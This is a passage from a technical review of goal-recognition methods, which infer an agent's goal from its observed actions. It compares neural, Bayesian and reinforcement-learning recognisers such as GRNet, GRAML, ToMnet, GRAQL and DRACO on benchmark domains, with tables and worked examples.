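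All three rules ignore which facts go together. Suppose half the agents want facts a and b, and the other half want c and d. Before any evidence, all four outputs are 0.5, so a candidate goal of a and c scores as high as the two real goals, although no agent wants it.

Goals in the benchmark contain 4 to 16 facts in the blocks domain and 2 to 4 in Logistics, so the size bias could affect the results. Chiari and colleagues do not break down their results by goal size, which leaves it unclear how often the bias causes mistakes.

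### GRNet against landmark counting

Chiari and colleagues compared GRNet with LGR, the landmark-counting recogniser by Pereira and colleagues. They used the version of LGR that gives more weight to landmarks shared by few candidate goals. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each recogniser identified the true goal when given 30 or 70 per cent of the actions, scattered through the plan. In Depots, trucks and hoists move crates between depots. In Logistics, trucks and aircraft deliver packages, and in Zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers between cities.

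| Domain | Candidate goals | LGR, 30% seen | GRNet, 30% seen | LGR, 70% seen | GRNet, 70% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 19–21 | 38.9 | 53.4 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Depots | 7–10 | 45.9 | 60.9 | 82.1 | 86.3 |
| DriverLog | 6–10 | 43.9 | 61.4 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Logistics | 10–12 | 50.1 | 65.7 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| Satellite | 6–8 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 90.3 | 93.7 |
| Zenotravel | 6–11 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 87.1 | 96.0 |

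GRNet was more accurate in every domain. Its average lead was about 16 points with 30 per cent of the actions visible and about 5 points with 70 per cent.

The scoring favoured LGR, which sometimes returned several goals tied for first place. Chiari and colleagues counted a tie as correct if it included the true goal. In a revised version published in 2023, they counted such a tie between k goals as only 1/k of a correct answer. This made little difference when most actions were missing. In the blocks domain with 30 per cent of actions visible, LGR's accuracy fell from 40.4 to 38.9 per cent. But with every action visible, it fell from 98.5 to 88.6 per cent, which put LGR behind GRNet, whose accuracy was about 92 per cent under either rule.

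GRNet had the advantage of training on problems in the same size range as the test problems, whereas LGR learns nothing from earlier cases. LGR's landmark counting is also weaker than planning when few actions are visible, so GRNet's large lead with 30 per cent of them doesn't show that it would beat a planner.

GRNet took an average of 0.06 seconds per case and LGR took 1.16 seconds. LGR's time hardly changed with the number of observed actions, so most of it was probably spent on preparation, such as finding landmarks. Landmark counting took almost no time in Meneguzzi and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the gap is due more to the implementation than to the method.

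Candidate lists are harder when the goals on them overlap. Chiari and colleagues measure this by giving each fact in the true goal a value of one divided by the number of candidates that contain it, then adding the values. If the true goal is {a, b, c} and the other two candidates are {a, e, f} and {g, h, i}, the total is 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. If the others are {a, b, x} and {a, b, y}, it is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1, or about 1.67. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these totals become 0.75 and 0.33, where a lower value means a harder case.

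The researchers sorted 900 Zenotravel cases into nine levels of difficulty. GRNet did worse on the harder ones, especially with 30 per cent of the actions visible. LGR's accuracy varied less but was lower than GRNet's at every level. GRNet's scoring rule would be expected to produce this pattern, because facts that two candidates share add the same amount to both scores, so the choice depends on the few that differ. LGR was more accurate on an older set of Satellite problems with very similar candidates, scoring 93.4 per cent against GRNet's 84.5 with 70 per cent of the actions visible. However, that set has only 84 cases, compared with 1,000 in the revised Satellite test.

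### Networks combined with planning methods

The simplest way to combine the two recognisers is to run both and add their scores. In the 2023 version, Chiari and colleagues apply a softmax to each recogniser's scores, so that each set sums to one, and pick the candidate with the highest total. With 30 per cent of the actions visible, average accuracy across the six domains was about 51 per cent for LGR, 66 for GRNet and 76 for the combination. The combination beat both recognisers in every domain at every level of observability. A gain this large means that the two recognisers often fail on different cases. However, the observer again needs the starting state and a description of every action. Chiari's *Deep Learning Approaches to Goal Recognition* also describes a version that uses the network for quick answers and a planner for slower analysis.

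Another option is to give the planner's costs to the network as inputs. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, do this for navigation. Let c(s, g) be the cost of the cheapest route from state s to goal g. After each step, they compute

c(s_{t−1}, g) − c(s_t, g)

for every candidate goal. On a grid where each move costs 1, the result is 1 if the agent has moved closer to g and −1 if it has moved further away. An LSTM processes these values in order and gives a probability for each goal.

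The step-by-step values preserve information that a single cost difference loses. Masters and Sardiña's formula uses only the agent's starting point and latest position. In one of Duhamel and colleagues' examples, an agent sets off in one direction and then starts to loop back. The formula gives two of the goals the same score, though the recent steps make one of them much more likely. Unlike the formula, a network can learn from examples how much weight to put on recent steps. Duhamel and colleagues also tried a version that requires less computation because it replaces route costs with straight-line distances, which don't require a planner.

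They tested both versions on recordings of pedestrians on a shopping street, using 391 paths for training and 98 for testing. Each pedestrian was heading for one of five places, often by an erratic route. Both versions were more accurate than the cost formula and than an LSTM given only the pedestrians' coordinates. With 98 test paths, however, getting one more path right raises accuracy by about a percentage point.

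The researchers then used StarCraft maps and tested the networks on arrangements of obstacles and goals that had not occurred in training. On 16-by-16 grids, the network given exact route costs did best, and the one given straight-line distances did worse than the formula. The exact-cost network performed poorly at 64 by 64 and took too much computation to train at 128 by 128, where the straight-line network gave the best results. When the researchers added random errors to the route costs on the small grids, both networks handled them better than the formula. The networks can handle new destinations because their input includes the goals' positions or the distances to them, but they have exactly five outputs, so a sixth candidate would require a new network.

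### Successors to GRNet

Several of GRNet's successors come from the same research group in Brescia. In one of these, *Regularised Loss Function for Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, Olivato, Chiari and colleagues keep the network and change only the loss. They argue that the original loss gives too much weight to goals with many facts. Almost all facts are false in any one example, so the network soon learns to give low outputs for all facts. A goal with 16 facts then produces about four times the loss of a goal with four, and training concentrates on the large goals. They therefore divide each example's loss by the number of facts in its goal.

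They tested this with 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the original training data, and the new loss gave higher accuracy in 64 of 72 comparisons. With 80 per cent of the data and 30 per cent of the actions visible, accuracy rose from 52.8 to 59.8 per cent in the blocks domain, but by only 0.7 to 2.4 points in the other five domains. In the blocks domain, accuracy with the new loss fell from 61.5 per cent with 70 per cent of the data to 47.9 per cent with 90 per cent. More data should not lower accuracy that much, so chance differences between training runs are probably large, and the smaller gains may be noise.

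A larger change is to predict the goal after every action, while the agent is still carrying out its plan. *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning* (Serina, Chiari and colleagues, 2025) does this with a network called CLERNet. Labelling every action in a training plan with the whole goal worked poorly, because an action may contribute to only some of the facts that make up the goal. If the goal is to have B on A and D on C, picking up B helps with the first fact and does little for the second. The researchers therefore label each action with the facts it helps to achieve, which they find by tracing causal links back from the goal. A causal link connects an action to a later action that needs its effects. When an action serves several facts, the more accurate of two labelling methods keeps only the label of the nearest action that depends on it.

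CLERNet then adds up its predictions over time and corrects for facts that cannot both be true. For example, once the agent stacks B on A, the network predicts that fact strongly, and CLERNet resets the running totals for D on A and B on C to zero. The score of a rival goal made up of those two facts therefore drops to zero. CLERNet still uses GRNet's sum to make the final choice.

Serina and colleagues compared CLERNet with GRNet and with a planner-based method that also uses landmarks. They used two measures of accuracy, both averaged over the test cases. The first is the share of steps at which the recogniser's top choice is correct. The second is the share of steps at which the top choice is correct and stays correct until the end. A recogniser that is wrong only at the second and third steps of a six-step plan scores 4/6 on the first measure and 3/6 on the second.

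| Recogniser | Correct at this step (%) | Correct from this step on (%) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with landmarks | 52.9 | 51.1 | 920 ms |
| GRNet | 57.1 | 50.9 | 6 ms |
| CLERNet | 59.8 | 56.0 | 6 ms |

GRNet is right more often than the planner-based method, but its predictions also change more often, so it has no advantage on the second measure. CLERNet does better on both measures, though its gains vary across the six domains and the planner-based method is still slightly ahead in Satellite. CLERNet is also less simple than GRNet, because it needs the starting state and a list of incompatible facts, and making its training labels requires knowledge of each action's preconditions and effects.

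Other work changes the input or the type of network. *Goal Recognition with Deep Learning and Embedded Representation of State Traces*, by Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, uses sequences of states instead of actions. Serina's *Deep Learning approaches to Goal Recognition* (2025) replaces the LSTM with BERT, a transformer. BERT first learns to fill in actions hidden from plans, which needs no goal labels. It then trains on labelled examples, with the starting state as an additional input, and produces one output per fact, as GRNet does. Serina reports average improvements over the state of the art of 8 per cent in Depots, 9 per cent in DriverLog and 4 per cent in Zenotravel, but does not name the system used for comparison or give the accuracies themselves.

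## Recognising goals that were absent from training

A goal can be new to an inverse model because it combines familiar parts in a new way. GRNet can handle this because it scores each fact separately and adds up the results. A goal that is new in itself is harder, such as a parking space that no training agent ever drove to. Even if the environment is familiar, a network with one output per goal has no output for that space. A new agent may also pursue an ordinary goal in a way that no agent in the training data did, so the observer has to learn its habits before its actions are of much use as evidence.

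### Candidate goals that change over time

*ODGR* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2024) uses the term online dynamic goal recognition for problems in which the candidate goals change while the environment stays the same. The recogniser first receives the environment's states and actions, then a set of candidate goals, and then trajectories to explain. Later, a new set of goals replaces the old one and more trajectories follow. In the paper's example, the observed agent is a researcher with a day off from a conference in Massachusetts. The candidate goals are at first nearby towns, then the attractions in Amherst once the researcher is there, and then the exhibitions in the natural history museum once the researcher is inside. An observer that treated these as three unrelated problems would have to learn about each set of goals from scratch.

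Shamir and colleagues divide the computing time into three parts. Domain learning is everything a method does before it knows the candidate goals. Goal adaptation is the preparation it does once a set of goals arrives. Inference is the time from receiving a trajectory to naming a goal. If n sets of goals arrive and the observer has to explain m trajectories in all, the total is

D + nA + mI,

where D, A and I are the times for domain learning, one adaptation and one inference.

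Methods differ mainly in which of these is large. Recognition by planning has almost no D or A, but it reruns the planner for every trajectory. Methods that train a reinforcement-learning agent for each candidate have a large A, which is acceptable for a fixed list of goals but burdensome if the list keeps changing. GRNet has a large D and almost no A, because any set of known facts can serve as a candidate immediately.

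One way to reduce A is to build the behaviour for a new goal from the behaviour for old ones. Shamir and colleagues trained agents to reach three corners of an empty 8-by-8 grid. Each agent has a table of the total reward it expects after taking each action in each cell. For a new goal, their method averages the three tables, giving more weight to corners whose direction is closer to the goal's direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. From cell (1,1), a new goal at (4,4) lies in the same direction as the corner (6,6), which gives a cosine of 1, and at 45 degrees to the other two corners, which gives 0.71. A softmax turns these cosines into weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

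Making a table this way took 1.56 seconds, while training an agent for the new goal took 485. If each of the three original agents also took 485 seconds to train, the method saves time from the fourth new goal on. With four candidate goals and a tenth of the path visible, the method had an F1 score of 0.8, against 0.9 for fully trained agents. With half the path visible, both had perfect scores. These results come from ten runs on a grid without obstacles, where an agent can reach a goal by heading straight towards it. The method also did well on a grid with two walls, but with only two candidate goals. Shamir and colleagues expect the averaging to fail where values change abruptly from one cell to the next.

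### Comparing trajectories

GRAML, the method by Shamir and Mirsky, uses metric learning, which trains a network to measure how alike two things are, in this case two trajectories. It needs only an example trajectory to recognise a new goal.

1. An LSTM reads each trajectory, and its input at each step is the state and the action. In the parking environment, these are the car's position, speed and heading, and its acceleration and steering.
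2. After the last step, the LSTM outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the trajectory. The network has two LSTM branches, one for each trajectory, but they share the same weights, so identical trajectories always get identical embeddings.
3. The Manhattan distance between the two embeddings v and w is the sum of the differences between their entries, d = Σ |v_i − w_i|.
4. The similarity is exp(−d). It is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

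Training uses binary cross-entropy, with the similarity as the predicted probability that the goals match. For a pair with the same goal, the loss is −log exp(−d), which equals d. For a pair with different goals, it is −log(1 − exp(−d)), which is very large when the embeddings are close and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. Training therefore pulls the embeddings of trajectories with the same goal together and pushes the others apart.

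GRAML needs one or more example trajectories for each goal in a new set. Given an observed trajectory, it cuts the examples to the same length as that trajectory, embeds all the trajectories, and picks the goal whose examples have the highest average similarity to the observed one. Shamir and Mirsky found that cutting the examples improved accuracy, although it prevents GRAML from computing their embeddings in advance.

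Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and a partly observed drive through the car park has the embedding (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The example for space A has (0.3, 0.5, 0.1), and the example for space B has (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The distance to A is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3, which gives a similarity of 0.74. The distance to B is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, which gives a similarity of 0.20, so GRAML picks A. As a training pair, the drive and the example for A would have had a loss of 0.30 if their goals were the same and 1.35 if they were different.

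These similarities are not a posterior. They need not sum to one, and two identical openings always have a similarity of 1, even if agents with every possible goal start out that way. In that case all the candidates tie, so the ranking is still sensible.

Using several examples per goal allows for more than one route, but averaging their similarities to the observed trajectory can select the wrong goal. Suppose goal A has two examples that follow different routes, with similarities of 0.74 and 0.10. Their average is 0.42, so A ranks below a goal whose examples both score 0.45, even though one of A's examples is the closest match. GRAML therefore works best if the network places different routes to the same goal close together, including for goals it never trained on.

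### Tests on new goals

Shamir and Mirsky tested goals that were not among the base goals (the goals the training agents pursued) in mazes where a ball has to reach a given point. For each pair of goals, they compared the raw trajectories and then the embeddings. Two trajectories to the point (8,8) looked very different step by step, but their embeddings were close together. The method relies on this similarity, but the evidence is a chart of individual similarities and not a success rate over many goals.

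In the parking environment, accuracy rose with the number of base goals, which Shamir and Mirsky attribute to the wider variety of trajectories the network could learn from. Accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew, since two of them were more likely to involve similar driving. Some decline would occur with any method, because a random guess is right a third of the time with three candidates but only a ninth of the time with nine.

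With one example per new goal in the parking environment, GRAML was consistently more accurate when it used a single goal-conditioned agent for 20 base goals than when it used five separate agents. Shamir and Mirsky attribute this mainly to the larger number of base goals, and would not expect the single-agent version to be more accurate if both versions had the same number. Its practical advantage is that it can handle more base goals without needing more agents.

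A later benchmark produced less clear results. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions in four continuous environments. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the recogniser is given the first 30 or 70 per cent of a trajectory.

| Environment | Separate agents, 30% seen | Goal-conditioned, 30% seen | Separate agents, 70% seen | Goal-conditioned, 70% seen |
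|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 79 | 82 | 94 | 96 |
| Parking | 93 | 54 | 78 | 84 |
| Maze with four rooms | 75 | 68 | 91 | 85 |
| Maze with an obstacle | 40 | 36 | 70 | 73 |

When the tests at 50 and 100 per cent are included, each version was ahead in eight of the 16 comparisons. The largest gap was in the parking environment, where the version with separate agents led by 39 points with 30 per cent of the path visible, the reverse of the earlier result. Its accuracy there fell when more of the path was visible, which suggests that chance plays a large part in these figures. The results don't support Shamir and colleagues' description of the goal-conditioned version as more accurate and more stable.

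### Obtaining an example for each new goal

GRAML needs an example of a new goal being carried out, whereas GRNet needs only a written description of the goal. The version of GRAML with separate agents gets its examples from an expert or a planner. In the grid environments, Shamir and Mirsky used Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that tries out many sequences of actions in simulation, which took an average of 75 seconds per goal. In the continuous environments, the expert was a reinforcement-learning policy that could already reach the goal. They count the adaptation time there as zero, which leaves out the time needed to obtain that policy. This is realistic only if demonstrations are already available, for example if a kitchen robot has watched someone cook a newly added recipe.

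The goal-conditioned version generates its own examples, which took 36 seconds per set of goals in the parking environment and 87 seconds with the robot arm. However, both the policy and the network must generalise to new goals. The policy must be able to reach each new goal, and the network must place the resulting trajectory near others with the same goal. If the base goals left out one end of the car park, the policy might fail to reach goals there, and GRAML would compare the observed trajectory with one that missed the goal. Training such a policy also requires an environment in which researchers can set the goal and the agent's input includes it. The 2025 benchmark did not yet offer this for its two grid environments.

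### Learning about an agent from its past

An example trajectory shows what pursuing a goal can look like, but not how a particular agent tends to pursue it. An observer can use the agent's earlier behaviour to infer this. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained an observer network to do so on several populations of agents. They called it ToMnet, after theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Several later systems build on ToMnet.

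ToMnet has three parts, which train together. The character net reads each of the agent's past episodes separately, turns each into an embedding, and adds the embeddings up:

e_char = Σ f(τ_j).

Because this is a sum, the order of the episodes doesn't matter, and the network can handle any number of them. With no past episodes the sum is zero, and the network relies on what it learned about agents in general. The mental-state net combines e_char with the agent's actions so far in the current episode into a second summary. The prediction net uses both summaries and the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the places it will visit. Among ToMnet's predictions, the object represents the agent's goal.

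The simplest experiment used agents that move at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. A parameter α sets how strongly the agents in a population favour one action over the others. After an observer sees an agent move left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 + α) / (1 + 5α) that its next move is also left. This is 0.96 in a population with α = 0.01, where almost every agent repeats a single action, and 0.25 in one with α = 3. ToMnet's predictions were close to the exact values for the population it trained on, and worse for agents from other populations. A network trained on both kinds of agent learned to predict both.

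Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that plan the best route to a preferred object. Each grid had four objects, and the agents differed in which one they preferred. After seeing a single past episode, ToMnet could predict which object an agent would take in a new grid. In another test, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step and so generally took the nearest object. If an agent had travelled to a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again from any starting position, but if it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted only that it would probably take a nearby one next time. This is correct because taking the nearest object is weak evidence of a preference for it.

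The agents in the third group were trained by deep reinforcement learning. Some could not see the grid, some could see nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of them and predicted the behaviour of 120 others. It also separated the agents without memory into those that explored by following walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers had not known about.

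Another test moved an agent's preferred object while the agent was too far away to see it. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, but it still predicted that the agent would head for the old location. It did so even when no objects had moved during training, so what it had learned applied to a new kind of event. The 120 test agents were less of a challenge because they had the same designs and preferences as the training agents and differed only in the random seeds used in training.

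### Later tests of learned agent models

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, object that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution, which makes it hard to tell how abstract its knowledge is. Their benchmark adapts experiments on infants, and its test tasks deliberately differ from the training episodes. In one task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. An observer who has understood the agent's goal should expect it to go to the same object, while one who has only learned its path should expect it to go to the same place. Infants expect it to go to the same object. The neural networks they tested did not show this kind of reasoning across the benchmark's tasks.

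*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy a learned model loses in unfamiliar situations. Its trials are 3D animations in four scenarios, which test expectations about preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and the effort an agent will make for a reward. Each scenario has several types of trial. A model receives one or more videos of an agent, then rates how surprising the agent's behaviour is in a new one. Accuracy is the share of video pairs, one surprising and one expected, in which the model gives the surprising video the higher rating, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

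One study compared an extended ToMnet with a Bayesian model that contains a planner and a physics simulator. The Bayesian model infers the agent's rewards and costs, simulates the path an agent with those rewards and costs would take, and measures how far the real path departs from the simulated one.

| Model | All trial types in training | One type left out | One scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|
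| Extended ToMnet | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| Bayesian model with planner | 96% | 94% | 94% |

When its training data included every type of trial, the extended ToMnet was about as accurate as a single human observer, who scored 91 per cent. Some of this accuracy came from predicting the easier path instead of inferring which object the agent preferred. In two types of preference trial, the agent always avoided the object behind the harder obstacle, and the network scored 100 per cent on both. In the other two types, where the obstacles gave no such clue, it scored 57 and 67 per cent.

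The network also failed on trials in which the surprising video shows the agent moving through a solid wall. When trained without these trials, it got only 5 per cent of the pairs right, so it nearly always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than going around or over it. This would happen if the network predicted a path close to a straight line.

The comparison favours the Bayesian model in one respect, because its designers gave it planning and physics, while the network had to learn both from fewer than 2,000 training trials. Both models received the exact position of every object, which an observer with a camera would not have. Shu and colleagues suggest that training on a wider variety of scenes might help the network. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) also uses a Bayesian model instead of a ToMnet-style network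 for the infant tasks.

A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) concludes that ToMnet-N, a version of ToMnet with an improved architecture and more varied environments, still succeeds mainly by recognising patterns and not by inferring mental states. Recognising patterns may be enough for an observer who only wants to know the goal, as long as the patterns still hold for the agents and situations it meets.

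*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a related network to help an agent cooperate with partners it has never trained with. In the cooking game Overcooked, the network assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of intentions, such as picking up an onion. It learns from labels that the game supplies. Such a network might recognise an unfamiliar partner's intentions, but only those on the list.

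## How reinforcement-learning approaches compare

An observer can also infer goals without an inverse model, by learning how an agent would act for each candidate goal. Reinforcement learning suits this strategy because it produces a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, without anyone having to specify what each action does. The observer trains one agent to reach goal A and another to reach goal B, then checks which policy better fits the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner perform the same inversion with a planner instead of trained policies.

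Bayes' rule already supplies a measure of fit. If π_g is the policy for goal g, the log-likelihood of a complete trajectory is

Σ log π_g(a_t | s_t),

plus a constant that is the same for every goal. One drawback of this sum is that a single action with zero probability rules a goal out, however well the rest of the trajectory fits. The best-known methods all use other measures, and their results depend heavily on which one they use.

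### GRAQL: a table of values for each goal

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) introduced GRAQL, which is based on Q-learning. For each candidate goal g, Q-learning fills in a table with an entry for every state and action. The entry Q_g(s, a) estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. Reaching the goal earns 100, and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. In a finished table, an action that reaches the goal immediately has a value of 100, an action that leaves one more step has a value of 90, and so on.

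The tables don't have to be fully trained, though. Amado and colleagues trained each one for only 500 episodes, or attempts at the task. Training for 10,000 or 30,000 episodes changed the length of the resulting plans by only about 5 per cent, sometimes for the worse. Whether the agent had reached the goal at least once usually mattered more than the number of episodes.

Dividing each value by the total for its state turns a table into a policy:

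π_g(a | s) = Q_g(s, a) / Σ Q_g(s, a′).

GRAQL then has three ways to compare a goal with the observations:

- MaxUtil adds up the table's values for the observed states and actions, and the goal with the highest total wins.
- The Kullback–Leibler measure compares π_g with an artificial policy that always takes the observed action.
- The divergence point is the first step at which π_g gives the observed action a probability of 0.1 or less. The later this happens, the better the fit.

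MaxUtil favours goals that are close by. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with goal B one step to its left and goal A five steps to its right, and it walks right. The first step has a value of 66 in A's table but 81 in B's, because the agent could still turn round and reach B in two steps. MaxUtil therefore ranks B first while the agent is walking away from it, and ranks A first only at the fourth step. The policies favour A from the start, since the first step has a probability of 0.55 under A's policy and 0.45 under B's. But these probabilities are close, so each step provides little evidence.

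The Kullback–Leibler formula that Amado and colleagues print can rank goals wrongly. It sums p log p over the observed steps, where p is the probability of the observed action under π_g, and treats a lower total as a closer fit. But p log p is lowest when p is about 0.37, so a policy that takes the observed action 37 per cent of the time would score better than one that always takes it. The formula ranks goals correctly only while every p stays below 0.37, as may often happen when a policy spreads its probability over four moves. A true Kullback–Leibler divergence also includes the actions the agent did not take, and Amado and colleagues' program may calculate it that way.

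Amado and colleagues compared GRAQL with Ramírez and Geffner's planning method on stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and navigation on a grid. Each domain had ten problems with four similar candidate goals. The table shows F1 scores.

| Domain | Actions seen | MaxUtil | Kullback–Leibler | Divergence point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Hanoi | 10% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
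| Grid | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Hanoi | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Grid | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The planner's low scores come mostly from ties between goals. At 10 per cent observability, its answer included the true goal in at least nine out of ten problems, but usually included other goals as well.

GRAQL also had more information than the planner. The trajectories averaged 8 to 12 steps, so 10 per cent observability means roughly one step. GRAQL received both the state and the action for that step, while the planner used only the action. A single state can reveal a lot, such as which blocks the agent has already stacked. When Amado and colleagues gave MaxUtil only the actions, it still did well in the blocks and Hanoi domains. Its precision on the grid fell to 0.23, about the same as guessing among four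 goals, because any given move is the best one in about half of all cells.

To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers inserted two wrong moves into each trajectory and had the agent continue to its goal. In the blocks domain with half the steps visible, the Kullback–Leibler measure's score fell from 1.00 to 0.40, while MaxUtil's fell only to 0.90. A wrong move can be very unlikely under the policy for the true goal, but its value in the table is only slightly lower than a correct move's, since the agent can soon undo it.

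Amado and colleagues acknowledge that learning a policy for each goal takes even more computation than running a planner for each goal. But the observer can learn the policies in advance, and processing an observation then takes almost no time.

### DRACO: neural networks for continuous spaces

A table needs an entry for every state, so it can't represent a robot arm's continuous state space unless someone first divides that space into cells. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) introduces DRACO, which replaces the table with two neural networks per goal. The actor takes a state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the state, which helps train the actor. During training, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. DRACO normally needs only the actor for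 recognition.

For continuous actions, such as how far to move a joint, DRACO has two measures of distance:

- The Wasserstein measure draws an action from the policy at each observed state, takes its absolute difference from the observed action, and averages over the steps.
- The Z-score measure averages |a − μ| / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's actions in that state.

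The Z-score and the expected Wasserstein distance can favour different goals. Suppose the observed action is 0.5. The policy for goal A has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its Z-score is 1. The policy for goal B has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its Z-score is 0.6, which makes B look like the better fit. The expected Wasserstein distance is 0.12 for A and 0.47 for B, so it favours A. The likelihood also favours A, by a factor of about 3.6. For a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is −z²/2 − log σ plus a constant, and the Z-score leaves out the log σ term, which penalises policies with a large standard deviation.

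This may help explain when each measure worked better. Nageris and colleagues found that Wasserstein did slightly better in the first 125,000 training episodes, when the policies' standard deviations had not yet settled, and that the Z-score did better after 150,000. Wasserstein also did better with noisy observations and when less than half of the trajectory was visible.

DRACO converts the distances into probabilities with a softmax that gives smaller distances higher probabilities, then applies Bayes' rule. Both distances are averages, so ten steps that each slightly favour goal A count no more than one such step. In a true posterior, the evidence from those steps would add up.

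On small grids, DRACO received images, GRAQL received coordinates and the planner received a complete model of the environment. All three identified the goal perfectly once half the trajectory was visible. Nageris and colleagues report that DRACO did best when 10 or 30 per cent was visible, but in their results for the grid with lava, the planner's F1 score at 10 per cent was 0.87, against 0.60 for DRACO and 0.56 for GRAQL. DRACO was also the most confident method there, on average giving its first choice about five times the probability of its second, although it was right in only six cases out of ten.

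For a simulated robot arm, GRAQL had to divide the space into cells of 0.03 centimetres, and DRACO was generally more accurate. DRACO's networks took up 8 megabytes and trained in an average of 13.5 minutes, while GRAQL's tables took up about 3,190 megabytes and trained in about 1,108 minutes. DRACO trained faster partly because it used a graphics processor and GRAQL did not. Both methods took about 0.1 seconds per inference, compared with 2 seconds for the planner.

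DRACO still needs a simulator to train in, and every new goal requires two new networks and another round of training. Its policies don't have to copy the observed agent perfectly, as long as each one resembles the agent's behaviour more when the agent has that policy's goal than when it has another.

### One policy for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy does not need retraining for each goal. The observer inserts each candidate goal into π(a | s, g) and checks which one best fits the observed actions. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026) tested this on the robot arm with a method called GC-AURA, training the arm to reach a random point in each episode.

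The shared policy took about 1,400 training iterations to become close to optimal, while DRACO took about 400 for each goal. On those figures, the shared policy needs less training in total when there are four or more goals. This may be true even with fewer goals, because its recognition was already perfect after 600 iterations with 10 per cent of the trajectory visible. DRACO's policies did not reach that level in the same test. However, the task was fairly easy for a shared policy, because the arm received a reward for every bit of progress and nearby targets require similar movements. If the shared policy performs poorly on a new goal, the observer can train it a little further on that goal or reuse a policy stored from an earlier problem.

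A change of environment is harder, since the same action may now have different effects. Meta-AURA, from the same paper, uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The training method looks for network weights θ that maximise

average over tasks i of J_i(θ + α ∇J_i(θ)),

where J_i is the expected reward on task i and α is the size of a training step. The aim is for the policy to do well after one further step of training on a task, even if it does badly before that step.

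Elhadad and colleagues trained Meta-AURA on mazes of 6 by 6 to 9 by 9 cells, then adapted it to an 11-by-11 maze with 500 more iterations of training per goal. DRACO trained from scratch for 1,000 iterations. With 1 per cent of the path visible, Meta-AURA's F1 score was 0.90 and DRACO's was 0.40. With 3 per cent visible, the scores were 1.00 and 0.90. The test had only ten problems with two candidate goals and ten with three. A score of 0.40 is worse than guessing between two candidates, so DRACO's policies were probably still poor at the start of the maze. On small grids, Meta-AURA needed about 100 iterations per goal, compared with 350 for DRACO, and was slightly less accurate in one of the four comparisons and equally accurate in the rest.

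These savings do not include the initial training, which took 150 iterations for the grids. Each iteration of meta-training covers several tasks, so it takes more computation than an ordinary one. Meta-AURA also requires all the environments to have the same kinds of states and actions, so it could not transfer from a maze to a robot arm.

### Learning policies by imitation

All these policies represent agents that are trying to maximise a reward the researchers chose. GRAIL, the method that Elhadad and colleagues used to recognise the habits of a person who walks to the shop through the park, learns a policy for each goal from demonstrations instead. It can use any of three learning methods:

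- Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, as in ordinary supervised learning.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and trains the policy to make this harder.
- Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works in a similar way but also learns a reward function that explains the demonstrations.

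GRAIL scores each goal by the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the observed ones. The tests used a 9-by-9 grid, with seven demonstrations per goal for training and three for testing. Agents took the shortest path in one condition and made needless turns before each action in the other. The table shows F1 scores with 30 per cent of the trajectory visible.

| Behaviour | Goals | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
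|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Needless turns | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

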